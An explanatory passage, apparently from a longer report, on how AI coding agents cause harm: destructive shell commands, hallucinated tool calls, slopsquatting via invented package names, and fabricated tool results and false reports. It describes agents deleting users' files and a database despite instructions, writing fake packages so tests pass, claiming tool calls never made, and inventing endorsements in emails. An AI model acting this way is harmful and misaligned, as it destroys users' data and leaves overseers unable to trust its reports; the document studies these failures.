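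People can make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on the hosting company Railway's forum, azarapersi describes running `migrate diff` with a production address as the shadow database and losing every table. This supports Madden (2026). *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* argues that such losses are failures of the tool more than of the agent. Madden notes that Prisma wiped the shadow database at the start of each run without asking for confirmation, so one misplaced address could erase real data.

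Madden was writing on Prisma's own blog to promote a new version that has no shadow database, and had a commercial reason to present the problem as one that software can solve. Madden is still right about the mechanism, because without a shadow database there is no address for it to misplace. But Madden also concedes that no tool can stop an agent with full credentials from connecting to the database directly and running whatever SQL it writes. In the July case, the developer had given the agent those credentials. A read-only account would have prevented the loss, whichever false belief led to the command.

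## Unintended shell commands

In the July 2026 case, the agent erased a database by running a program from the shell, without writing any SQL itself. A shell lets an agent run any program its account is allowed to use, so a false belief about a folder, an option or a software package can lead to damage well outside the task.

### What makes a shell different from a fixed tool

A fixed tool such as `get_order` does one job, but a shell tool accepts any command, or even a whole program. One extra word can change the effect completely. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis of the log from a run in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of a user's Mac. The agent had run this command:

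```sh
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The program `rm` deletes files, `-r` makes it delete everything inside a folder too, and `-f` turns off confirmation prompts. The first three arguments look like project folders, but `~/` stands for the user's entire home directory. Because `~/` is a valid path, `rm` did not reject it.

The effect of a command also depends on things its text does not show, such as the shell's working directory, the values of its variables, the links on the disk and the versions of the installed programs. For example, `rm -r build` deletes `/srv/shop/build` when the shell is in `/srv/shop`, but `/srv/shop/test/build` when it is in `/srv/shop/test`. An agent can check all of this, but only by running more commands.

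Many shell commands print nothing when they succeed, so after a deletion the agent receives the same empty observation whether it removed ten unwanted files or ten thousand needed ones. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking the company's coding agent, Codex, to remove unnecessary files from a project folder. According to the user, Codex began deleting files across the whole C: drive, and the first sign of trouble was a series of "permission denied" errors for files it could not delete. Nobody has verified the account, but it is consistent with shells printing messages only for failed deletions.

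### Missing paths and the wrong folder

The simplest mistake is to name a path that does not exist:

```sh
cat reports/2025.txt
```

The program `cat` prints a file. If the file is missing, the agent gets the message "No such file or directory" and can look for the right name. A missing path is more dangerous as a destination. Suppose an agent wants to move two scratch files into a folder called `archive`:

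```sh
mv january.txt archive
mv february.txt archive
```

If the `archive` folder exists, both files end up inside it. If it doesn't, the first command renames `january.txt` to `archive`, and the second replaces that file with `february.txt`, so the January file is lost. Normally neither command prints anything. Writing `archive/` with a trailing slash would have made the first command fail with an error.

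An agent can also be wrong about the current directory, the folder from which the shell interprets short paths. Some harnesses keep one shell open for the whole run, while others start a new one for each call. With the second kind, an agent might run `cd /srv/shop/test` to enter the test folder, then list the log files in its next call:

```sh
ls *.log
```

The new shell starts in its default folder, perhaps `/srv/shop`, and lists the live shop's logs. The agent may take them for test logs and later delete them. In an example from Shan and colleagues, an agent runs `python reproduce.py` from a folder that does not contain the script, and the command visibly fails. If that folder had contained another script with the same name, the agent would have run the wrong program.

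Full paths don't depend on the current directory, but the agent can still be wrong about what a path contains. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (2026) reports that the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

### Empty variables and links

A shell variable is a name that stands for a piece of text. The following command shows what can go wrong without deleting anything, because `echo` only prints the words that follow it:

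```sh
echo rm -r "$CACHE"/*
```

If `CACHE` holds `/srv/shop/cache`, the shell prints a command that would delete that folder's contents. If the variable is unset, the shell replaces it with nothing and the pattern becomes `/*`, which matches every top-level folder on the computer. Without `echo`, the command would delete everything the account has permission to delete. An agent can easily cause this by setting the variable in one call and using it in the next, if its harness starts a new shell for each call. Writing `${CACHE:?}` instead of `$CACHE` makes the shell stop with an error when the variable is empty.

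A variable can also hold the wrong value. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (2026) describes how the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clean up the temporary files agents leave behind. During a test of the script, Claude deleted 700 GB of Guillemot's data and a week's work. The article attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", which usually means that two parts of a program use the same name for different things.

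Links cause a similar problem with folders. A symbolic link is an entry on the disk that points to a file or folder somewhere else. Suppose `preview/photos` is a link to `/home/ana/photos`. This command then lists the original photos:

```sh
ls preview/photos/*
```

Replacing `ls` with `rm` would delete the originals, but `rm -r preview` would remove only the link. Predicting the result requires knowing that the link exists and how the command treats links.

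Another user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* lost about 240 GB after redirecting standard Windows folders, such as Downloads and Documents, from the C: to the D: drive. The agent may have mistaken where the files were because of the redirection, though the user's report does not establish this.

### Misremembered options and unnoticed failures

Most shell programs have options, short codes that change what the program does. A model can easily confuse them:

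```sh
head -c 20 orders.csv
```

To get the first 20 lines of a file, an agent should use `head -n 20`. If it uses `head -c 20`, it gets the first 20 bytes, which may be less than one line. In an example from Shan and colleagues, an agent tried to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file with `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200`. The tool expects a file name after the search term, so it looked for a file called `100`.

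Syntax that is correct in one shell can be wrong in another. Gizmochina's *single character in ai generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) reports that a user asked Codex for a script to remove Python's cache folders on Windows. The PowerShell script passed the deletion to an older Windows shell, `cmd`. Codex had put backslashes before the quotation marks, which works in some shells but not in this combination. The command deleted the contents of the user's F: drive. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* calls it a typo that anyone could have made. The mistake resembles dialect confusion in SQL, but a database normally rejects syntax from another dialect, while Windows ran this command with a different meaning.

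Programs with many functions allow more such errors. In Git, which records versions of a project's files, `git reset` leaves edited files as they are, but `git reset --hard` overwrites them. In *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, yurukusa writes that three users reported between 25 April and 8 May 2026 that Claude Code had run Git commands that destroyed work they had not yet recorded.

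The last mechanism is an earlier command that failed without the agent taking notice. Here the name of the test folder contains a typing error:

```sh
cd /srv/shop/tset; ls
```

The first command fails, but the shell still runs the second because a semicolon separates them, so `ls` lists the folder the shell was already in. If the agent had joined the commands with `&&`, the shell would have run the second only if the first succeeded.

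Sometimes the shell itself reports success after a failure. Every command returns an exit status, a number that is zero if the command succeeded. When a pipe, written `|`, sends one command's output to another, the shell by default returns only the status of the last command:

```sh
false | cat
echo $?
```

The program `false` always fails, but `cat` succeeds, so the second line prints 0. Developers and agents often shorten a long test report by piping it to `tail`, which shows only the last lines, and the shell may then report success even though the tests failed. rulestack's *The test gate that passed a failing build* describes an automatic check that approved a broken build because of a fault involving pipes and exit codes. An agent that trusts such a status has been misled by its observation and has not made anything up, whereas an agent that carries on after reading "No space left on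 device" has ignored a correct observation.

### Hallucinated calls in real coding runs

Shan and colleagues measured how often coding agents make calls that cannot run as intended. They used public records of SWE-agent, an open-source agent, trying to fix reported problems in Python projects. They kept at most one failed and one successful run per problem, which reduced the 80,036 runs to 4,398, with 120,801 calls. Software flagged error messages and rejected commands, and two researchers then examined each flagged case along with the state of the files just before the call. They confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls, or 7.9 percent of all calls.

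| What the call got wrong | Share of hallucinated calls (%) | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| A path given to the agent's file editor | 36.2 | 946 |
| A Python package or module to import | 24.5 | 689 |
| A name inside a Python module | 17.5 | 471 |
| The arguments of one of the harness's tools | 12.7 | 101 |
| A path or current directory in a command that ran | 7.2 | 249 |
| The open file or line number in the editor | 2.0 | 131 |
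| The version of a program or package | 0.04 | 1 |

The harness itself rejected 4,880 of these calls, about half of the total. These were not general shell commands, and most were rejected because the agent had asked its file editor to open a path that did not exist. The other 4,715 failed when they ran, usually because a Python script tried to import something that was missing. Wrong arguments for the harness's tools were concentrated in few runs, averaging 12 per affected run, so some agents evidently kept making the same kind of error after the harness had rejected it.

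At least one hallucinated call occurred in 46.6 percent of failed runs and 32.3 percent of successful ones. This does not show that the calls caused the failures. Failed runs were longer, averaging about 30 calls compared with 16, and so had more opportunities for error. The difference per call is smaller, with hallucinated calls making up 8.2 percent of calls in failed runs and 6.2 percent in successful ones.

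The researchers measured recovery in 1,606 episodes that began with a failed command whose target they could identify. In 1,120 of them, the agent eventually ran the command correctly, after a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). In the other 30.3 percent, the agent never retried the command. These runs continued for a median of 18 more steps and ended in failure, although the agent may have failed for other reasons.

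The study leaves out most silent errors, so it would not have counted the lost January file, the empty variable or the link to the photos as errors. But its count is broad in another respect, because it doesn't distinguish between an agent that was sure a path existed and one that was checking whether it did.

The 7.9 percent figure comes from a selection of 2024 runs, four fifths of which were failures, so it is not a general error rate for coding agents either. The same team's automatic checker found hallucinated calls in 79 (16.6 percent) of 475 newer runs with the model Qwen3.8. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks differed and the checker misses more than a quarter of the cases that people identify.

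### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026, in Russian) gives the most detailed account of the commands. *«Я щось зламав»* (InternetUA, 2026, in Ukrainian) adds background about the task.

The developer was working on Windows with software that analyses past stock option prices. The agent's instructions were to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The developer gave it eleven repair jobs, and the first ten went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies used for testing.

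1. The agent found that the project's existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a script of its own to delete the old copy first.
2. The mirror contained 614 junctions, a type of Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk. These led to the live project.
3. The agent's script entered the junctions and deleted the files it found there, but left the junctions themselves in place.
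4. The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror.
5. The deletion also reached the folder in which Git stores the project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it had lost the contents needed to restore them. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another server.
6. After the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message. In the English wording that Fadilpašić (2026) uses as the title of *'I broke something'*, it admitted the damage.

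The evidence is weaker than this level of detail suggests. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and the press reports all go back to one developer's Reddit post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026) says the post has since been deleted.

The published accounts agree on the immediate cause but do not establish whether it was a hallucination. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says that the agent treated the junctions as real folders. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report, calls the fault a scripting error. Both can be true, since the agent wrote the script and would have included any false belief it held in the code.

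Under Shan and colleagues' definition, the call was probably sound, because the paths existed and the script ran. It was hallucinated under Liu and colleagues' definition from the first section, because a script that deletes everything under the mirror implies that everything there is a copy, and the disk's contents contradicted that. Zhang and colleagues' classification depends on what the agent had read. If an earlier listing had marked the folders as junctions, the agent contradicted its own observation. If it had never looked, it relied on an unchecked assumption. If it knew about the junctions but wrongly believed that its deletion command would skip them, it misremembered the command.

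There is less reason to blame a defect in someone else's tool for the September loss than in the July case, when Prisma's software erased a database without asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a new script because the existing one could not update the mirror, but the existing one deleted nothing, and Windows junctions are supposed to lead to other folders. The loss came from a defect in the agent's new script, and most likely from a false belief about the folders. A human programmer could have made the same mistake.

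The case also shows that reading an agent's commands may not be enough to catch such an error. A command that runs a cleanup script can contain little more than the script's name, while the code that deletes files is in the script itself. To catch the error, someone approving that command would have had to read the script and know about the junctions.

### Invented package names

Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They install packages, ready-made pieces of code that others have published in a registry. The main registries are PyPI for the Python language and npm for JavaScript. An agent can install a Python package with one command:

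```sh
pip install package-name
```

If the model invents a package name, the registry normally has no such package and the install command fails. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the package names they invent, and publish malicious packages under those names. The next agent that invents one of these names then installs the malicious package instead of getting an error. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out that installing a Python package can run its code immediately, so the attack may succeed before the agent uses the package.

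This attack is called *slopsquatting*. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word, and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it in April 2025. Typosquatting, an older trick, relies on people mistyping a real package's name.

Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large study of invented package names at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

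*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same programming questions and five newer models, which produced 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries and used the packages' creation dates to identify names that did not exist when the models wrote them.

| Model | Invented, all package mentions (%) | Python (%) | JavaScript (%) | Answers with an invented name (%) |
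|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

These rates are close to those of the best commercial models of 2024, so models had improved little on this measure in two years. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in the second column and the lowest in the last because it declined to give usable code for 31.5 percent of the questions. All five models now have successors, whose rates may differ. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low.

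DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the table, did about as well as the others, but small open models that people run on their own computers do worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including ones with 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that 24.7 percent of the Python packages they named did not exist. The problem also affects languages without a central list of short package names. In Go, a package's name is usually a web address, and *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the github.com addresses in generated install commands were invented.

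### What counts as an invented package

Python packages often have one name for installation and another for use in code. A programmer installs `opencv-python` but writes `import cv2`, so a study that looks up `cv2` in the registry could count correct code as a hallucination. Earlier versions of Churilov's study made this kind of mistake, and correcting it, along with smaller errors, lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth. The eight-model study would have reported 32.3 percent instead of 24.7 if it had counted modules that come with Python as missing packages.

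The same issue affects a result in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026). Raj and Sahu tested two Llama models and flagged 179 of 823 package names, or 21.7 percent. Half of the flagged names did not exist. The other half were on PyPI, but a classifier judged them suspicious, for example because they had few maintainers. Raj and Sahu describe these as squatted names or poor imitations of well-known packages. However, 36 of these roughly 90 flags were for `pil`, and `PIL` is the correct name for importing the real package Pillow, so much of the code behind those 36 flags was probably sound.

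The confusion still matters for an agent with a shell, because the agent might respond to a failed import of `PIL` by running `pip install pil`, which requests a package of that name from the registry instead of Pillow. Agents often face failed imports, which made up about a quarter of the hallucinated calls in Shan and colleagues' study.

The wording of a request also has a large effect. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes *induced* hallucinations, in which the user asks for a package that does not exist, from *natural* ones, in which the model invents the name unprompted. Raj and Sahu's smaller model still produced a flagged name after a retry in 0 to 10 percent of routine tasks, but in 40 to 73 percent of tasks designed to elicit invented names. An average over both kinds of task depends mostly on how many of the second kind the researchers included.

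### How often someone registers the name

An attacker needs package names that models invent repeatedly. Churilov found 104 that all five models produced. These were less than 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct invented names but accounted for 42 percent of all mentions of invented names. More than half of the 104 differ by a single character from the name of a registered package. Attackers cannot register every one of the 104, because the registries block some names and a few belong to namespaces that an organisation controls.

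Churilov's list of names was public by accident from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which made it possible to test whether publication attracts attackers. By the end of that period, someone had registered 1 of the 104 listed names and 24 of the 2,178 unlisted names, about 1 percent of each group. The groups were too small to detect any but a large effect, and not every registration is an attack, since researchers and defenders reserve names too. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used by malicious packages that the registries had removed.

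At present, an invented package name usually causes an ordinary error. Most of the remaining risk comes from a few commonly invented names, because a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

These studies count package names in generated code, not installations by agents. Churilov excludes agents that can look up a package before naming it, which may do better. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* gives indirect evidence that agents can detect some bad names. When attackers planted false setup instructions in a project's documentation, agents were much better at detecting a suspicious package name than an untrustworthy source. But those names came from an attacker, and an agent may be less likely to flag a name that its own model produced.

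An agent that cannot get a real package may write a fake version of it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) gave agents projects that needed a package from a private server they could not access. The only ways to make the projects' tests pass were to change the tests or write a replacement for the missing package. One agent, SetupX, has reported a successful setup when the tests passed only because of such a replacement.

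## Fabricated results and false reports to users

A harness usually passes the agent's final message to the user unchecked, even if the message reports an action the agent never took or misstates a result it received. Anyone who can read the trajectory can compare the message with what happened, but a customer or a stranger who gets an email from the agent sees only the message.

### Results without a tool call

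Some fabricated results come from the harness as much as from the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested 13 agents with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. In its harness, a model calls a tool by writing a line that begins with "Action:" and ends the run with a line that begins with "Final Answer:". The model should stop after the action and wait for the observation. Some models wrote both lines at once, as in this simplified example:

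```text
Action: get_weather {"city": "Mumbai"}
Final Answer: It is 31 °C and sunny in Mumbai.
```

The model wrote a valid tool call and a final answer together. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without executing the call, so the user received a temperature that no tool had supplied. A stop sequence, a string that makes the model stop writing as soon as it appears, would have prevented this, but the harness didn't set one. Commercial models finished 469 runs without executing a tool, and in 462 of them the model had written a tool call and a final answer together.

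When no tool had run, some models invented a result, while others left a placeholder, described what they intended to do or declined.

| Model | Runs without a tool call | Fabricated results in those runs | Share of all runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 190 of 200 | 131 | 65.5 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 200 | 97 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78 of 200 | 52 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81 of 200 | 46 | 23.0 |
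| GPT-4o-mini | 120 of 200 | 29 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 of 200 | 28 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 of 200 | 24 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2 of 200 | 1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini fabricated results equally often overall. GPT-4o-mini skipped the tool in most runs but fabricated a result in only a quarter of those, while GPT-4.1-mini rarely skipped it but almost always fabricated a result when it did. Changing the harness would help with both models, but GPT-4.1-mini also needs training to report that it has no result.

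These counts come from an LLM judge. A rule-based classifier gives lower rates, from 0 percent for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5 percent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The judge also flags 96 percent of the runs that the classifier flags, but the classifier misses about a third of the runs that the judge flags, so its rates are minimums.

The interface made a large difference for Qwen2.5-14B, which called a tool in 61 percent of runs in this text format and in 93.5 percent with its built-in calling format. In the text format, it invented a result without calling a tool in 26 percent of runs. The study did not measure fabrication with the built-in format, but the model could have done this in at most 6.5 percent of those runs, since it called a tool in the rest.

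All 13 models are now old, and many current agents use built-in tool calling, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The simulated tools probably did not cause the fabrications. In a pilot with 80 other tasks, four OpenAI models confidently answered without a successful tool call in 13.8 percent of runs with simulated tools and 11.6 percent with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter.

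An evaluator who reads only the answers can easily miss this failure. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4 percent when the study first graded answers by matching words against a short description of each task. It scored 5.6 percent when a program recomputed the correct tool output and compared it with the whole run. People who had only the task descriptions made similar mistakes. A panel of three annotators disagreed with the program on 18 runs, and in eight of these the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. Gemini-2.0-Flash also looked unusually robust in an earlier test with corrupted arguments, because it made almost no calls to corrupt.

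In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often said it had run code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned these claims, the model defended them, and in one conversation it said it had run the program on a laptop. Transluce suggested that missing memory might contribute, because OpenAI's reasoning models could not see their private reasoning from earlier turns. A model asked where a number came from therefore had no record to consult.

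### Invented tool output in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code reported a related problem in May and June 2026, after the release of Claude Opus 4.8. *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026) describes an agent that told a user flights cost $891 per person before its search had returned anything. The search then returned a price of about $645. In other reports, the model acknowledged the behavior, promised to stop, and did it again in its next turn.

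The model sometimes reported tool calls it had never made. On 10 June, a user searched the raw log for a call the model said it had made and didn't find it. Two days later, another user reported that the model claimed to have edited files and published a software release on GitHub, again with no matching calls in the log.

*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) traces many of the cases to parallel tool calls. When Claude Code runs several tools at once and one fails, the harness may cancel the others and return empty results or a cancellation notice for them. According to GitHub issue 63538, the model then invented the missing output, along with an instruction that the user had never given. An invented user instruction is more dangerous than invented output because an agent could treat it as permission for its next action.

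Claude Code uses structured tool calls, so a structured format alone doesn't prevent fabrication. In the flight case, as in the weather example, the model wrote the result before the tool could supply it. But these are user reports, with no count of how many runs went well, and the site that explains the parallel-call mechanism also sells a handbook about such failures. Some users said going back to Opus 4.7 solved the problem, but Yurukusa had no controlled test to confirm it.

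### Answers that misstate the tool's output

An agent can also call the right tool, receive correct data and then misreport it. *ToolHACE* divides these errors into four categories. Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's forecast, and the tool returns 24 degrees and an 80 percent chance of rain. The last column of the table gives each category's share of 2,155 faulty answers that models produced without being prompted to make errors.

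| Category | Example | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "It will be 27 degrees." | 14.2 |
| Unsupported addition | "It will be 24 degrees with a good chance of rain, as is usual in June." | 29.8 |
| Omission | "It will be 24 degrees." | 32.7 |
| Impossible action | "Rain is likely, so I can book you an indoor table", with no booking tool | 23.3 |

Some of the 23.3 percent probably just added facts that had no basis in the tool's output, rather than offering to do something impossible. The judges who labelled these answers saw the user's question, the tool's output and the answer, but not the list of available tools. They also used a looser definition that covered any factual content without a basis in the tool's output.

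To collect natural answers, the researchers had four small open models write the final reply in 2,500 conversations where a tool had already returned its output. This gave 9,163 usable replies. Two LLM judges assessed every reply, and GPT-4o reviewed the cases that both had flagged and a sample of their disagreements. The error rate was about 24 percent if all 2,155 faulty answers came from this set. The models had between 2 and 26 billion parameters, so leading models may do much better. The tool calls and their outputs came from an existing dataset, so choosing the wrong tool cannot explain any of these errors.

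These errors vary widely in severity. A remark about typical June weather rarely hurts anyone. An omission can be worse than a contradiction if the missing item is important, as when an agent leaves a medicine out of a patient's medication list.

An answer can be unfaithful to a tool's output and still be correct. If a broken weather service returns 310 degrees and the agent reports 31, the true temperature may be 31. The agent should still mention the discrepancy, because the user has no other way to learn that the service is broken.

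### How well detectors work

Natural errors are slow to collect and label, so most of *ToolHACE* consists of sound answers that the researchers made faulty with a single edit. To create a contradiction, they often kept the answer and changed the tool output it was based on. In one example, a tool converts a printing colour into red, green and blue values of 184, 147 and 115, and the answer reports those numbers. The researchers changed the tool's values to 95, 72 and 54 and left the answer as it was.

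For unsupported additions, the researchers deleted fields that the answer relied on from the tool's output. For impossible actions, they added a sentence offering to do something that required a tool not on the agent's list. For omissions, a model rewrote the answer without something the user had asked for. Each edit also gave the exact location of the error, except for omissions, which leave no wrong words to mark. Ten people checked 500 of the 48,741 examples and agreed with the labels 90 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the category.

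Artificial errors can leave clues that real ones lack. In an early version, 99 percent of the impossible offers ended with a sentence starting "Would you like". A detector could have learned to recognise the phrase instead of comparing the answer with the tools. The researchers reworded these endings and gave some sound answers similar ones. Answers with additions were also unusually long, and answers with omissions unusually short, so the researchers added sound answers of similar length.

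They then tested detectors on two tasks, recognising a faulty answer and marking the faulty words. If $P$ is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct and $R$ the share of real errors it finds, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is high only when both are high. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Detector | Recognising a faulty answer | Marking the faulty words |
|---|---|---|
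| GPT-4o with instructions only | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 with instructions only | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B trained on errors in document-based answers | 72.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B trained on *ToolHACE* | 95.4 | 79.0 |

A model with only 2 billion parameters outperformed far larger ones after training on the right kind of example. But its training and test examples came from the same editing procedures, and the researchers may not have found every clue those procedures left. The score of 95.4 is therefore probably too high for errors that occur naturally.

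Omissions were especially hard to detect for models without special training. The three models given only instructions scored between 38 and 58 on omissions, although these were the most common natural error. To detect an omission, a model has to identify which parts of the tool's output the user needed and then check whether any are missing from the agent's reply.

Contradictions were the hardest errors for the best detector to locate, with a score of 71.8 compared with 83.5 for additions. The scoring method may explain part of this difference. If $A$ is the passage that the detector marks and $B$ the faulty passage, the answer counts only if

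$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \geq 0.75.$$

If the error is "27" and the detector marks "27 degrees", the passages share two of ten characters, so the ratio is 0.2 and the detector gets no credit. This imprecision is acceptable when a harness only has to hold back a faulty message.

*ToolHACE* mostly covers cases where the tool returned useful data, but agents also misreport failures. Wu Long's *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code* describes a user who asked the agent OpenClaw for a Python script to summarise a data file. The shell returned "python: command not found". The agent then gave the user made-up column names and row counts and said it had saved the script, but the script file did not exist.

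In a similar case, the software itself may have misled the agent. According to *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user's bug report, the "Accept all" button in Google's coding tool Antigravity could finish without writing anything to disk, so the agent might reasonably have believed that the files existed. But it also reported test results and sample log entries for code that wasn't there, which the button failure does not explain.

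### False reports to people outside the run

In April 2025, an AI support agent for the coding tool Cursor told customers that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. The software had started logging them out when they switched computers, but there was no such policy. Customers couldn't check the claim against a disk or log, as a developer can when doubting an agent's report. The message didn't change any database, but some customers announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions before the company corrected it.

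A false report after an accident can also make the damage harder to undo. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything. The agent then said that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it, but someone who trusted the agent might have given up.

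The best-documented series of false messages comes from AI Village, a project that gives agents built on different companies' models their own computers, internet access, and open-ended goals. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. The models had also invented most of the addresses, a form of hallucinated argument, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone, which limited the harm from the false statements.

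Many of the false claims grew out of one misreading. The agents had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they were promoting it to charities. Only Heifer International replied, and it declined twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the reply "shows they read and reviewed our tool" and told the other agents that the charity had validated it. Over dozens of emails, the claim grew:

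- Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and later that a senior director had tested it.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and added one or two other charities that were supposedly about to do so.
- Claude Opus 4.1, which had initially understood its own rejection correctly, ended up describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

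Shared mistakes cannot explain all of the false claims. When the same agents promoted a puzzle game, none of them had misread a reply, but their emails still became inaccurate, usually after the first five to ten. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers used the game in class, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from those teachers and figures for how many people played. GPT-5 showed the same pattern in its seven emails, while the seven from Gemini 2.5 Pro were accurate. The comparison is weak because these two models sent so few emails.

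Claims can grow in the same way on public websites. *The Fabrication Firewall* (2026) describes a Claude Code agent that had permission to post on several platforms and published false technical claims on eight of them in 72 hours. The agent described a session that had processed 196,626 tokens as one of 12 million, and by the third day it was writing about sessions of a trillion. It may have treated its earlier posts as evidence for the later ones, as the agents in AI Village did with one another's messages.

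People or other agents can sometimes catch an agent's false report when they are able to check it. Sonnet 3.7 announced that its online shop had an Instagram page and that it had sent promotional emails. A follower of the project wrote in to say that neither was true. In another case, human viewers voted on whether o3 should keep leading a group of agents, and o3 reported a result in its favour without checking the votes. Sonnet 3.7 counted them and found that 9 of 13 were against o3.

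### What developers' tests measure

AI companies publish some results on fabricated tool use in *system cards*, which describe how a model was tested before release. Anthropic has tested its models with two sets of 500 prompts. One set contains requests that need an unavailable tool, such as a shell or a database. The other contains prompts that refer to missing material, such as an attachment that wasn't included. The model passes if it points out the problem instead of making something up. The table combines results from the cards, as reported in *Honesty & Hallucinations* and *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026).

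| Model | Passed with a missing tool (%) | Passed with missing material (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5 | 91.8 |

Earlier models often wrote out both a tool call and a made-up result, as though a shell or database had responded. Opus 4.7 improved so much on Opus 4.6 that a hallucination rate from early 2026 can be badly out of date for a model released a few months later. Anthropic also describes Claude Sonnet 5's hallucination results as markedly better than those of Sonnet 4.6.

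A good score on this test does not rule out the failures in Claude Code. Those users' agents had working tools, but the results were late or the harness had cancelled the calls. A model can learn to report that it has no shell and still invent the output of a shell that hasn't returned anything yet. A test would have to delay, cancel or blank out real results during a run to measure this kind of invention.

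The article on Opus 4.7 compares Anthropic's failure rates of around 10 percent to OpenAI's rates of 5.8 percent with web browsing and 10.9 percent without it. These rates aren't comparable, because OpenAI's figures count responses that contain incorrect information, not cases where a model responds as if it had used a missing tool.

OpenAI treats some related behaviour as deception. It introduced a group of deception tests with the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and repeated them for later models. The card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking* adds two behaviours that OpenAI had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. The second involves a real tool call, so a program that only checks whether a tool ran would not detect it.

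### Hallucination or deception

Anthropic calls such failures in its models "input hallucination", while OpenAI classifies similar ones as deception. The terms imply different causes, since a hallucinating agent states what it takes to be true, while a deceptive one has the truth available and states something else.

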